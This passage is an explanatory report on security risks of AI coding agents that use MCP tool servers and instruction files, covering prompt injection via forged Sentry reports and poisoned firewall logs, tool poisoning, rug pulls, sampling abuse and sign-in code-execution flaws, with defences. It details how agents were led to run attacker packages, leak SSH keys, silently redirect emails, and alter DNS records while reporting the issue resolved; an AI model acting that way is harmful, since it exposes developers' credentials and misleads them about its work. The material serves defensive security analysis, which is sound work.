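# Security risks of AI coding agents that use tool servers and persistent configuration files, and the defences recommended for them

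## How coding agents, tool servers and configuration files work together

A coding agent is a language model and a surrounding program that together read and edit code, run commands and call other software over many steps until they finish a task. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. The first version of Copilot came out in 2021 and only helped developers while they typed (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*). Its successors accept a goal such as "fix this bug", then open and change the files and run the tests with little supervision.

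Tool servers and configuration files have made these agents more useful. Tool servers connect them to outside systems such as a bug tracker or a database. Configuration files, which the agent's program loads at the start of every session, describe how a project works and what the agent may do in it. Attackers can exploit both, because text or code that reaches the agent through them can control a program that has the developer's access.

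### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. The program around it, called the client (or the harness by Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code), turns some of that text into action. The client sends the model its context, which is all the text gathered so far: standing instructions, the user's request, file contents and command output. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for instance "read file" and a path. The client checks the request against its permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the context. It then sends the context back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

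Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent might do when asked to "fix the failing tests". It runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the previous one returned, instead of following a preset order. An attacker who has written part of an error message or source file can therefore influence what the agent does next.

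### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

A coding agent's built-in tools cover files, the command line and the web. To reach other systems, the client connects to a tool server, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In its release announcement, the project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds account for many such downloads, so the number of users is much smaller. The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the project's roadmap schedules the next for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

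Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the whole application the "host" and uses "client" for a connector inside it that communicates with exactly one server. Developers generally use "client" to mean the whole application, such as Claude Code or Cursor. A server can offer tools, which are functions the model may call; resources, which are pieces of data such as a file or a record; and prompts, which are templates for requests.

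Tools matter most for security. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the expected arguments. The model reads these descriptions to choose a tool for the task. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them without a person choosing them. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server and adds the result to the model's context. A result may contain text, images, audio, links or structured data. A server can declare a schema for its structured results, and clients should check results against it, but the schema fixes only the structure of the data, so a string field can still contain any text, including instructions to the model.

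The same specification sets out several safeguards, most of them as recommendations ("SHOULD") rather than obligations ("MUST"). A person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients should show users what data they are about to send to a server, so that private data is not sent unnoticed. The protocol prescribes no particular interface, so the protection a user gets depends on the client. One obligation is that clients must treat annotations, a server's own statements about how its tools behave, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol also allows a server's list of tools to change, so an agent may later call tools that differ from those the user reviewed.

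A tool server can run locally or remotely. In the local case, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) calls stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the developer's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. In the remote case, Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a server that somebody else operates. A local server runs like any other program under the developer's user account, so a malicious one can do harm before the model calls any of its tools. A remote server has no direct access to the developer's machine, but its operator sees whatever the agent sends to it and can change the server's behaviour at any time without the developer updating anything.

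The July 2026 revision made each request independent, replacing the opening handshake and ongoing session used in earlier revisions. Each request now carries its own protocol version, and a client can learn a server's capabilities in advance through an optional discovery call. The revision also deprecates sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, so older accounts of attacks through it remain relevant for now.

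Under the protocol's design principles, the client keeps the conversation history, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see inside other servers. This is a sound way to separate programs, but the client still combines the descriptions and results from all servers into one context for the model. Text returned by one server can therefore lead the model to call a tool on another, even though the two servers never communicate directly.

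### Prose for the model and settings for the client

Each session starts with an empty context, so whatever an agent should know every time has to come from files. Some of these files hold prose for the model to read, while others hold settings that the client applies. Both kinds are short text files, often in the same repository folder, so it is easy to overlook how differently they work.

Configuration files written in prose are called instruction files. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, Cursor uses a folder of rules, Copilot uses copilot-instructions.md, and many agents use AGENTS.md. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects have adopted AGENTS.md. Claude Code ignored that file for a long time but now reads it when a project has no CLAUDE.md. Judging by the sample that dos Santos and colleagues print, a typical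 instruction file contains commands for installing dependencies and running tests, a few style rules and some notes on workflow. Because these files normally include commands for the agent to run, an extra command would not look out of place.

According to Anthropic's guide to these files, the client sends CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, the instructions that the client's maker puts at the start of every conversation. The model therefore receives the file's contents in the same way as a message from the developer. It tries to follow them, but Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, and when two instructions conflict, the model may follow either. Claude Code also keeps "auto memory", a file of notes that the model writes for itself about the user and the project, and similarly loads the start of that file at each session.

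McMillan measured how loosely a configuration file controls an agent. He put one instruction in the file, telling the agent to begin every new or modified function with a certain comment, and ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two codebases. Without the instruction, the comment never appeared. With it, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% for each further function the agent wrote in a session. The decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only during his analysis. The length of the file and the position of the instruction made no detectable difference. A harmless comment is only a proxy for a security rule, but the result matters for both developers and attackers. The agent will sometimes fail to follow a developer's instruction to "never send data to outside addresses", and an attacker who slips a line into the same file faces the same uncertainty.

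The client enforces settings whatever the model decides. In Claude Code, a settings file can contain allow rules, which let a class of commands run without asking the user, and hooks, which are shell commands that the client runs at fixed events such as the start of a session. Project settings can also name tool servers for the client to start. Enforcement by the client helps defenders, and Anthropic tells organisations to put real prohibitions in settings and use CLAUDE.md for guidance. But a hostile hook can run before the model has received any input, so training the model to resist manipulation would not stop it. Clients therefore ask the user to declare a folder trusted before they act on its most dangerous settings.

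### A session in a web-shop repository

Suppose a developer at a firm with a web shop opens the shop's repository in her client, which connects to two tool servers. The first is a remote server for an error tracker, a service that collects crash reports from the live shop, and she has logged in to it. The second runs on her laptop and can read and write issues, branches and pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before merging) on the firm's code-hosting service. This server holds an access token for her account, and the token also gives access to the firm's other private repositories. She types, "Fix the latest reported error."

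By then, the client has read her personal settings and those in the repository, which declare the two servers and contain an allow rule for the test command. It has loaded the repository's AGENTS.md, which her colleagues have edited over the years. It has also launched the code-hosting server, contacted the error tracker, and requested a list of tools from each. It has built the opening context from the system prompt, the instruction file, any saved notes, and the information the servers supply about themselves. Clients differ in the order of these steps and in how much they load. Claude Code at first includes only the names of the tools and each server's general instructions, and fetches a tool's full description when the model looks for it. Clients that don't do this load every description at the start.

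The loop begins when the model requests the latest report from the error tracker. The client makes the call and adds the returned report to the context. The report contains the error message, the place in the code where the crash occurred, and the data that caused it, which in this case is the text a customer typed into the delivery-address field at checkout. The model then requests the checkout code, finds that it fails on certain characters, and proposes an edit. It runs the tests, which the allow rule permits without the developer's approval. Finally, it requests a pull request through the code-hosting server, and the client may or may not require the developer's approval first.

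Nothing has gone wrong in this session, but by the end the context contains text from the client's maker, the developer, her colleagues, the publishers of two servers and an unknown customer of the shop. All of this text has influenced the model's actions.

### Prompt injection

If that customer had typed an instruction into the address field instead of an address, the model might have followed it. This is prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it came from its user or operator. The term dates from 2022. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in content that the agent will read, instead of sending it to the model directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect form. A recruiter has a model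 score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

His title refers to SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. Many websites build a database query by pasting a visitor's input into a command written in the language SQL. A visitor who types SQL into a search box can then change what the command does. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the application fixes the command beforehand and passes the visitor's input separately, as a value. The database engine itself enforces this separation and never executes the input, so the defence does not depend on recognising hostile input.

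A language model has no counterpart to this. The system prompt, the developer's request, the instruction file and the crash report reach it as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words in which it processes text), and it computes which token is likely to come next. Clients label the parts, and developers train models to give more weight to the user's words than to text in a tool result. David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. They make an injection less likely to work, but they cannot guarantee that the model will treat a given sentence only as data. He thinks it quite likely that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. This argument, based on how the models work, does not show how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model, but it does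 explain why a low measured success rate does not mean the vulnerability has been fixed.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The comparison shifts attention from the injected text to the model's privileges. If the model can be confused, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

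### Whose authority the agent uses

A coding agent's tools are powerful because the agent acts as the developer by default. Anthropic describes Claude Code's command-line access as "any command you could run", which covers package managers, scripts and version control. On a working laptop, these commands can often read keys and passwords that other programs have stored in the developer's home folder, and can reach internal systems behind the company's firewall. Tool servers add more credentials. According to the MCP roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens, which work for anyone who has them and do not expire when the task ends. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it cannot undo its changes to a remote database or deployed service.

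The web shop example shows that an agent's powers can be badly matched to the material it works on. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that followed the rule strictly would lose access to the repository when it read a crash report containing a stranger's words, so it could not fix the bug. Clients can restrict what an agent may do, ask the developer before risky steps, or run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses they can reach. Each of these measures makes the agent less convenient to use, and much of the dispute over defences is about how much inconvenience developers will accept.

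### Who the attackers are

The attacker with the least access can only place content where an agent will read it. In the example, this is any visitor to the shop who can cause a crash. For a public project, it is anyone who can open an issue, and for an agent that searches the web, it is anyone with a web page. This attacker needs no account at the firm, but the attack works only if the model treats the text as an instruction.

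Someone who can contribute to the repository has more ways to attack. A contributor whose pull request the firm merges can change the instruction file that the model reads in every later session, the settings that the client applies, or both. A stranger whose repository a developer downloads to try out is in an even better position, because the stranger controls the same files and no colleague has reviewed them.

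Developers choose to install tool servers and plugins (bundles of servers, hooks and instructions), which gives a dishonest publisher several ways to attack them. The publisher can hide instructions in a tool description (an attack called tool poisoning), return false results, or bypass the model by putting malicious code in a program that the client will start. An attacker can also take over an honest publisher's account. If an attacker stole the password of the maintainer of the web shop's code-hosting server, the next update would reach every developer who had installed the server while it was trustworthy, and on many machines it would run without new approval from the user.

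## Hostile instructions in the content an agent reads

A visitor to the web shop has no control over the developer's client, tool servers or settings, but the visitor's words still reach the model through the crash report, which the agent must read to fix the crash. This can happen even when all three are trustworthy and work as designed. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names repositories, pull requests, git histories (the record of a project's past changes) and replies from tool servers as places where an attacker can leave instructions. Attackers can also use code comments, README files, issues and web pages. An issue in a public project can lead an agent to copy material out of the developer's private projects. The client loads AGENTS.md in every session, so instructions an attacker leaves there reach the model each time.

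### A forged error report

In June 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack it called "agentjacking". The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an outsider can get a coding agent to run code on a developer's machine by sending one false report to Sentry, a popular error tracker.

Sentry has to accept reports from strangers. When a web page crashes in a customer's browser, the browser sends the report, so the page's code contains a key called a DSN (Data Source Name) that anyone can read. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. When only people read the reports, a false one could do little more than waste a developer's time.

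In the attack described by Muncaster (2026) in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker copies the key from the site's source code and sends Sentry a fake error report. Some of its fields contain text in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. When a developer later asks an agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's tool server, and the Markdown produces headings and paragraphs that look just like those in Sentry's own template. Under a heading such as "Resolution", the text recommends a command that downloads and runs a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. If the agent runs the command, the attacker's code has the developer's full privileges. Tenet Security says the code can reach data including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

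The text reads as diagnostic guidance because the developer has asked for a fix and the error report offers one, under a heading that an error tracker might well use. An agent with a command line can check whether the reported error fits the code, or look up a package before running it. Tenet Security therefore goes too far in arguing that the agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a report came from a real crash. But the agent does not make these checks reliably, and nothing in the report prompts it to.

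In the web-shop example, the customer could write only in the address field, but a forger who takes the key from the checkout page writes the entire report, including the headings. The forger can also send it repeatedly, so that it is likely to be the latest when the developer types "Fix the latest reported error." The agent fetches the report, finds a crash with a recommended diagnostic, and asks to run the command. The developer's allow rule covers only the test command, so her client would normally ask her first, but she would see a diagnostic for the error she asked about. If she agrees, the code runs under her account, where it can probably read the access token that her code-hosting server holds and use it to read the firm's other private repositories.

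Tenet tested the method with its own package, which only confirmed that an agent had run it. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the method worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. Agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company valued at about $250 billion, ran the package. Muncaster reports an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, and adds that agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

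*Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) attributes the 85% to Claude Code alone. Permission settings also matter, because every successful attack required either a client that ran the command without asking or a person who approved it. The most widely repeated figure, 2,388, is the number of organisations whose Sentry keys Tenet Security found exposed, and many of them may never have connected an agent to Sentry. The 100 organisations where agents ran the package are better evidence, but Tenet describes the runs as "controlled testing", so it is unclear how many happened during a developer's ordinary work. All the figures come from Tenet, and its conclusion that only control of the agent at run time can stop the attack suits its own line of business.

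Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to Tenet's account in The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string from the tests. Sentry has a point, since it cannot require a login from every browser in which a page crashes. But its tool server could mark the fields that outsiders fill in and strip their formatting, which would remove the counterfeit heading, although the words would still reach the model. The reports by Muncaster, Hackread and The Next Web quote no reply from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor, whose clients ran the command.

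### Firewall logs, alerts and pull requests

Tenet presented a further set of attacks, which it called "ghostjacking", at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. In one, the attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks. The firewall copies the request's User-Agent header, a line in which a browser normally identifies itself, word for word into its log of blocked requests. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that Tenet filled this line with text resembling security scanner output reporting a fault in the site's DNS records, which direct a domain's web traffic and email.

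SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack in which a firewall, working as intended, logged a request containing an attacker's text. A Cursor agent reviewing the log had permission to read it and to change the site's Cloudflare settings. The agent "repaired" the site's records so that the attacker could reroute traffic to his own domain, then reported the issue as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model.

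The number of firms this affects is less clear than the headlines suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. But the percentages it gives later are the shares of Fortune 500 companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%), whether or not an agent reads their logs. SC Media reports that Tenet counted at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

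The Datadog attack closely resembles agentjacking. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys in public web pages, and anyone with such a key can plant a false alert containing a false remedy. On Sentry, Tenet also routed an attack through Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, which analyses errors. When a coding agent asked about the planted report, Seer returned the attacker's remedy as its own finding, and the coding agent ran the command. The coding agent could no longer tell that the text came from a stranger. A client that labelled raw error data as untrusted but accepted Seer's analysis would have missed the attack.

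Tenet reported these attacks to the three companies in June. Before the talk, its researchers told SC Media that everything had been "where fixable, fixed", but that the platforms acknowledge they cannot fix the underlying pattern themselves. Tenet has released a free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, Agent-JackStop, which denies network access by default, requires approval for every command and blocks attempts to read credentials. It also instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted, but this is hard to rely on because, in Tenet's own tests, agents ran the code despite such instructions.

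Pull requests give attackers a similar opening, particularly where an agent reads them automatically. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security, a firm that builds agents for automated penetration testing. Meged put a tidy bug report in the description of a pull request. An agent read it before any person did, extracted a few shell commands, got the surrounding program to approve them, and posted their output in the discussion thread. He tried this on three vendors' public repositories, and Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. The last round required no connection to an attacker's server.

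Anthropic patched each flaw and paid Meged a bounty for each. He also tested Google's Gemini CLI agent, and Google published an advisory with the highest severity score. Meged considers the injected text only the means of delivery, and attributes the flaws to how the client determines what to trust. His evidence supports that view, because if the client had refused the commands or withheld their output, the secrets would not have leaked, regardless of what the model had read.

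### Why suspicious phrases are rare in a good injection

The best-known form of prompt injection is an order to ignore all previous instructions. A model can recognise it because honest documents seldom contain such an order and because it conflicts with the user's request. Training models to favour the user's instructions helps only when the planted text conflicts with them. In Tenet's attack, the two don't appear to conflict, because the developer wants to remove an error and the error report offers a way to do it. Until the package runs, obeying the attacker looks the same as obeying the developer.

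The same property defeats a filter that searches incoming text for suspicious phrases, because installation guides, README files and legitimate bug reports are full of commands to install a package or run a diagnostic. The recommended command was dangerous because of who published the package and what code it contained, and neither appears in the text of the report. Sentry's filter could recognise Tenet's test string because Tenet had already used it, but a different package name or a reworded sentence would get past such a rule.

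A stricter filter could remove every command. That might be acceptable for browser crash reports, since genuine ones seldom include advice to install a package. In a README file, however, it would delete the installation instructions the agent needs. Detectors that use a language model to judge a text's meaning can do better than a list of phrases, but they must still determine whether an ordinary-looking command is malicious.

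Attackers can also adjust their wording to the model. For the August demonstrations, Tenet used one AI session to write the attack and another as its target, with memory switched off so that they could not share information. According to SecurityWeek, the first session used each refusal to learn what wording the target would accept, and revised the text until the attack succeeded. This was a laboratory test by the firm promoting the attack, and it gives no success rate for undisguised text with the same goal, so it does not establish how much the disguise helped. Still, the test shows that refusals can help an attacker, at least one who can rehearse against the same model in private.

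### How the developer's request changes the risk

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacker's material fixed and varied what the developer asked for. The hostile material is code in a project's build or test files rather than written instructions to the model, so the attack only requires the agent to build the project or run the tests, as the developer requested. The experiment is still relevant to prompt injection because it measures how an agent handles hostile content that appears as an ordinary part of the task.

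The researchers took 20 real open-source projects in four programming languages and planted code that sends a secret to an outside server. In one version the code was visible in the file, and in the other the file only called a script hidden deeper in the repository. Each agent worked in an isolated container with a stand-in for the attacker's server, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the secret reached that server. They also recorded an alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent warned the user about the hostile code or refused to execute it.

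The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, divided equally among four tasks.

| Task given to the agent | Where the hostile code was | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite | Test file | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | Test file | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
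| Fix a reported bug | Test file | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

An agent asked to run the tests leaked the secret about five times as often as one asked to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low rates for bug and feature tasks to their narrower scope, since the agent inspects and changes selected files and is less likely to execute the poisoned one.

That explanation does not cover the difference between testing and building, since both involve running the project's code. In runs where the agent had read the poisoned file, agents running tests leaked the secret in 51.3% of cases and raised an alert in 11.3%, while agents building the project leaked it in 26.4% and raised an alert in 35.7%. These figures come from a breakdown whose totals differ somewhat from those in the table. In one matched pair from axios, a JavaScript library, the agent setting up the project noticed a suspicious installation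 step and gave a warning. The agent running the tests treated the poisoned file as part of the test equipment and kept rerunning it. The two tasks used different files, so part of the gap may come from the files themselves, as build scripts are a well-known hiding place for malware.

Zhu and colleagues varied the wording of the requests using prompts from screenshots that users had posted on X and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu. They kept 635 prompts after filtering and grouped them by style. They then chose three styles (chatty and vague, very terse, and vague with typing errors) to compare with a plain baseline. A language model rewrote each task in each style, so the requests imitate real users' wording but were not written by those users.

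The style of a request mattered much less than the task. Only terse requests had a statistically significant effect, lowering the odds of a successful attack by 29% (confidence interval 2% to 49%). The paper gives two incompatible explanations for this, first that the agent explores the project more thoroughly because it has so little to go on, and so discovers the poisoned files, and elsewhere that it does less. The data favour the second explanation, since terse requests led to slightly fewer alerts than the baseline, and in the paper's example the agent ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the hostile code. Requests with typing errors led to somewhat more successful attacks and fewer alerts, but the difference could be due to chance.

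The researchers propose that clients rewrite users' requests into a standard, well-specified form. Their results give little support for this as a security measure, because the well-specified baseline was more vulnerable than the terse style. A client that expanded every terse request might therefore expose the agent to more hostile code.

The experiment also compared agents with no skills, agents with ordinary productivity skills, and agents with additional security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. The security rules led to more alerts but did not significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. A late warning would still help a developer by telling her that she must replace her keys.

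Smaller comparisons covered Codex with GPT-5.5, the open-source agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In all of them, running tests was the most dangerous task and produced the fewest alerts. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex and least often against Claude Code. But Tenet's firewall attack worked nine times out of ten on the same Sonnet model, so a good result against code planted in test files evidently does not carry over to prose planted in a log.

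These percentages apply only once hostile content is in place and the agent has started on a task that may lead to it, so they are not the chance that a developer will suffer an attack. Tenet's attacks also require a connected tool server and a developer who asks about errors at the right time. Zhu and colleagues let the agents perform every operation without approval. A developer who reviews commands, or a sandbox that blocks outside connections, could stop some of the attacks they counted. But their hostile code used a simple, publicly documented command, and an attacker who had rehearsed against a particular agent might do better.

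Attackers who can reach many developers do not need a high success rate. If someone poisoned a popular library and a thousand developers asked their agents to fix bugs in it under the conditions of the experiment, the attacker would collect secrets from about 86 of them at 8.6%, the lowest rate in the table.

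## Tool servers that deceive or attack the agent

In Tenet's attacks, the tool servers belonged to honest companies and only passed on a stranger's text. An attacker who controls a server can also deceive the model through tool descriptions, change the tools after the developer has approved them, and, in some clients, send requests to the developer's model. Several clients have let a remote server run code on the developer's machine during sign-in.

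### Instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, published the first account of tool poisoning, *MCP Security Notification*, on 1 April 2025. Its demonstration used a server with a tool that takes two numbers to add and a free-text note. The tool's description instructs the model to first read two files and copy their contents into the note, and claims that the tool will not work otherwise. One file is Cursor's list of tool servers, which often contains their credentials. The other is the developer's private SSH key, which lets her log in to other machines. The description also tells the model to talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

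When the developer asks for a sum, the model reads the files with the client's own file-reading tool and passes their contents to the addition tool as the note. The server receives the note and returns the correct sum. When Invariant Labs tried this on Cursor, the client asked for confirmation before the call but showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view hid the key.

Tool descriptions are harder to treat with suspicion than crash reports. A model can usually fix a bug while ignoring every instruction in the crash report, but it can't use a tool without following the instructions in its description. Legitimate descriptions often contain instructions to call one tool before another or to fill in an argument in a certain way. The instructions in a poisoned description have the same form and differ only in the actions they specify.

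A server can mislead the client as well as the model. It can falsely annotate a tool as read-only, and a client that relies on the annotation may skip the approval prompt. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on its blog that a tool without annotations is treated by default as potentially destructive and as a possible source of outside content. Many servers supply no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. The defaults don't protect against false annotations, so the user then depends on the client to follow the rule that annotations from an untrusted server should not be trusted.

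### Steering the tools of other servers

A poisoned description can work even if the model never calls the tool it belongs to. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trustworthy server that sends email and to a malicious one that again offered only addition. The addition tool's description included an instruction that the email tool had to send every message to one particular address, supposedly to avoid a technical problem. The agent sent the user's emails to that address even when the user had named another recipient. It did not mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the email call. The email server could not detect that another server's text had altered the recipient, because the request was valid and came from an authorised client.

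In the web shop, whoever controls the error tracker's server could use this method against the code-hosting server. The tracker's login gives no access to the firm's code. But the attacker could write in a tool description that a copy of every fix belongs in a certain public repository, and the agent could then put it there through the code-hosting server, using the developer's token. Claude Code reduces this danger by fetching full descriptions only on demand, so the description of an unused tool may never reach the model. Each server's general instructions still load at the start, however, and a hostile publisher can write those too.

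A simpler attack is to copy another tool's name. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names be unique within a server (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but two servers can still offer tools with the same name, or with names that differ only in a hyphen or a capital letter. A hostile server can copy the name of the tool that creates pull requests and describe its version as newer or more reliable. If the model chooses the copy, the server receives the proposed code and can report success. A client can separate exact duplicates by putting the server's name in front of each tool's name, but the model must still choose between two plausible tools from their publishers' descriptions.

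### Changes after approval

A server can offer a harmless tool until the developer approves it, then replace the description with a poisoned one. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to attacks on package registries, where a publisher adds harmful code to a package that people already use. The model receives the new description after the client next requests the list of tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server change its tool list because honest servers need to, for instance when they add a feature. The protocol also lets the list depend on the user's authorisation, but the list must not vary from one connection to another. An honest server therefore shows a security reviewer the same tools as any other user with the same rights. A dishonest server can ignore the rule, or recognise its target by the authorisation token and change the list for that user alone.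 Clients can subscribe to notices of changes, but a dishonest server can fail to send them.

A rug pull is harder to trace when the new description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. The developer may have approved the addition tool months ago and not used it since. After the change, her emails go to the attacker. Invariant Labs points out that the session log contains only calls to tools she trusts.

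The publisher can also change the program behind a tool without changing its name, description or arguments. A tool that fetches crash reports, for example, can start keeping a copy of everything the agent sends it. A client that compares descriptions would not detect the change.

### Requests to the developer's model

Sampling reverses the usual direction of a request. The server sends a prompt, the client runs it on the developer's model, and the server receives the answer. This lets a publisher offer, for example, a document-summarising tool without paying for its own model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious server to test sampling in a coding assistant it did not name. The server offered a code-summarising tool that added instructions hidden from the developer whenever it sent code to the model.

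In the first test, the extra instructions asked for a short story after the summary. The model wrote about 1,000 more words at the developer's expense, but she saw only the summary because the client condensed the tool's output before displaying it. In another test, the instructions made the model include a rule for later replies in its answer. The answer became part of the conversation, so the assistant answered the developer's next question in the style of a pirate. Finally, the researchers got the model to call a tool that wrote a file to the developer's disk. The assistant mentioned the file in the middle of the summary, where she was unlikely to notice it.

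Unit 42 cautions that the hidden story depended on how this client displayed results, and that other clients may show the full text. The remaining tests are weaker evidence about sampling than they seem. Any tool can return an instruction in its result, so a hostile server can influence later replies without sampling. The malicious server also supplied the file-writing tool and ran on the developer's machine, so it could have written files without the model's help. Sampling would matter more if the file-writing tool belonged to a different server, or if the malicious server were remote. Sampling's most distinctive danger is that a server can steal model usage the developer pays for.

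The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling and also changed how it works. A server can no longer send a sampling request on its own initiative (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It must instead answer a client's call by stating what it needs, and the client then repeats the call with the model's output attached. This change alone would not have stopped Unit 42's server, which made its requests during a tool call. The project advises publishers to use a model provider directly, which moves the cost to them.

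Clients that still support sampling can limit the damage. Unit 42 recommends capping the length and frequency of requests, keeping the conversation history out of them, and requiring the user's approval for any resulting tool call. It also recommends scanning requests for typical signs of injection, but this scanning has the same weaknesses as other filters for suspicious phrases.

### Code execution during sign-in

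Some attacks by servers exploit ordinary programming errors in the client and do not involve the model. They often occur when the client connects to a remote server. Many remote servers require the user to sign in through OAuth, a standard in which the user logs in on a web page and the client receives an access token to act on their behalf. The client does not know the login page's address in advance, so it requests it from the server and opens whatever address the server returns.

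JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious server run any command on a developer's Windows machine. The flaw was in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients built for local servers to remote ones. To open the login page on Windows, mcp-remote used a library that inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. A malicious server could supply an address that PowerShell would partly interpret as a command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had little control over what they did. JFrog, which sells software for securing package supply chains, rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer promptly fixed it in 0.1.16.

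Even without owning the server, an attacker on the same local network as the developer could intercept an unencrypted connection and substitute an address. JFrog therefore advised users to update, and to connect only to trusted servers over HTTPS.

More than a year later, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found almost the same flaw in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that a remote server could run code on Windows, or in the Linux environment Windows provides, during sign-in and without further action by the user. Versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 were vulnerable. Pillar Security reported the problem privately at the end of August 2026 and published it on 19 October.

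Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers are "outside their threat model", but it fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. The important change was an update to the library that opens the address, which now quotes the address correctly so that PowerShell treats it as text. The new version also checks that the address is of an acceptable type, but Pillar Security says this check alone would not have been enough, because an ordinary-looking HTTPS address can also carry the command.

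Anomaly's position is reasonable for local servers, which already run under the developer's account. But this flaw gave the operator of a remote server access to the whole machine, and the developer had not granted that access by signing in. Anomaly's view of the threat may also explain why it issued neither a security advisory nor a CVE number, the identifier that public databases use to list a vulnerability. Without these, tools that check installed software for known flaws do not report the old versions, so a firm may not learn that it needs to update.

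Researchers have found similar errors in many other clients. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) demonstrated one in Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* demonstrated another in the editors VS Code and Windsurf, where a server could make the client open a harmful file. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58062* records a flaw of this kind in a VS Code plugin on Windows. A researcher who publishes as rucnyz found a separate flaw in OpenCode, which inserted the server's error message into its failed-login page without neutralising any code in the message. That code could then use OpenCode to run commands.

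Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now forbids clients from opening an address through a command shell. Clients must also accept only web addresses, and unencrypted ones only for tests on the same machine. Following both rules prevents a login address from reaching PowerShell, even if the client cannot recognise that the address is malicious. The guidance also warns about addresses that the client fetches while looking up how to sign in. If the client runs on a company's server, a malicious tool server can direct it to internal systems, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The guidance recommends blocking private network addresses and checking redirects, since an acceptable address can forward the client to an internal one.

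### Tokens and the confused deputy

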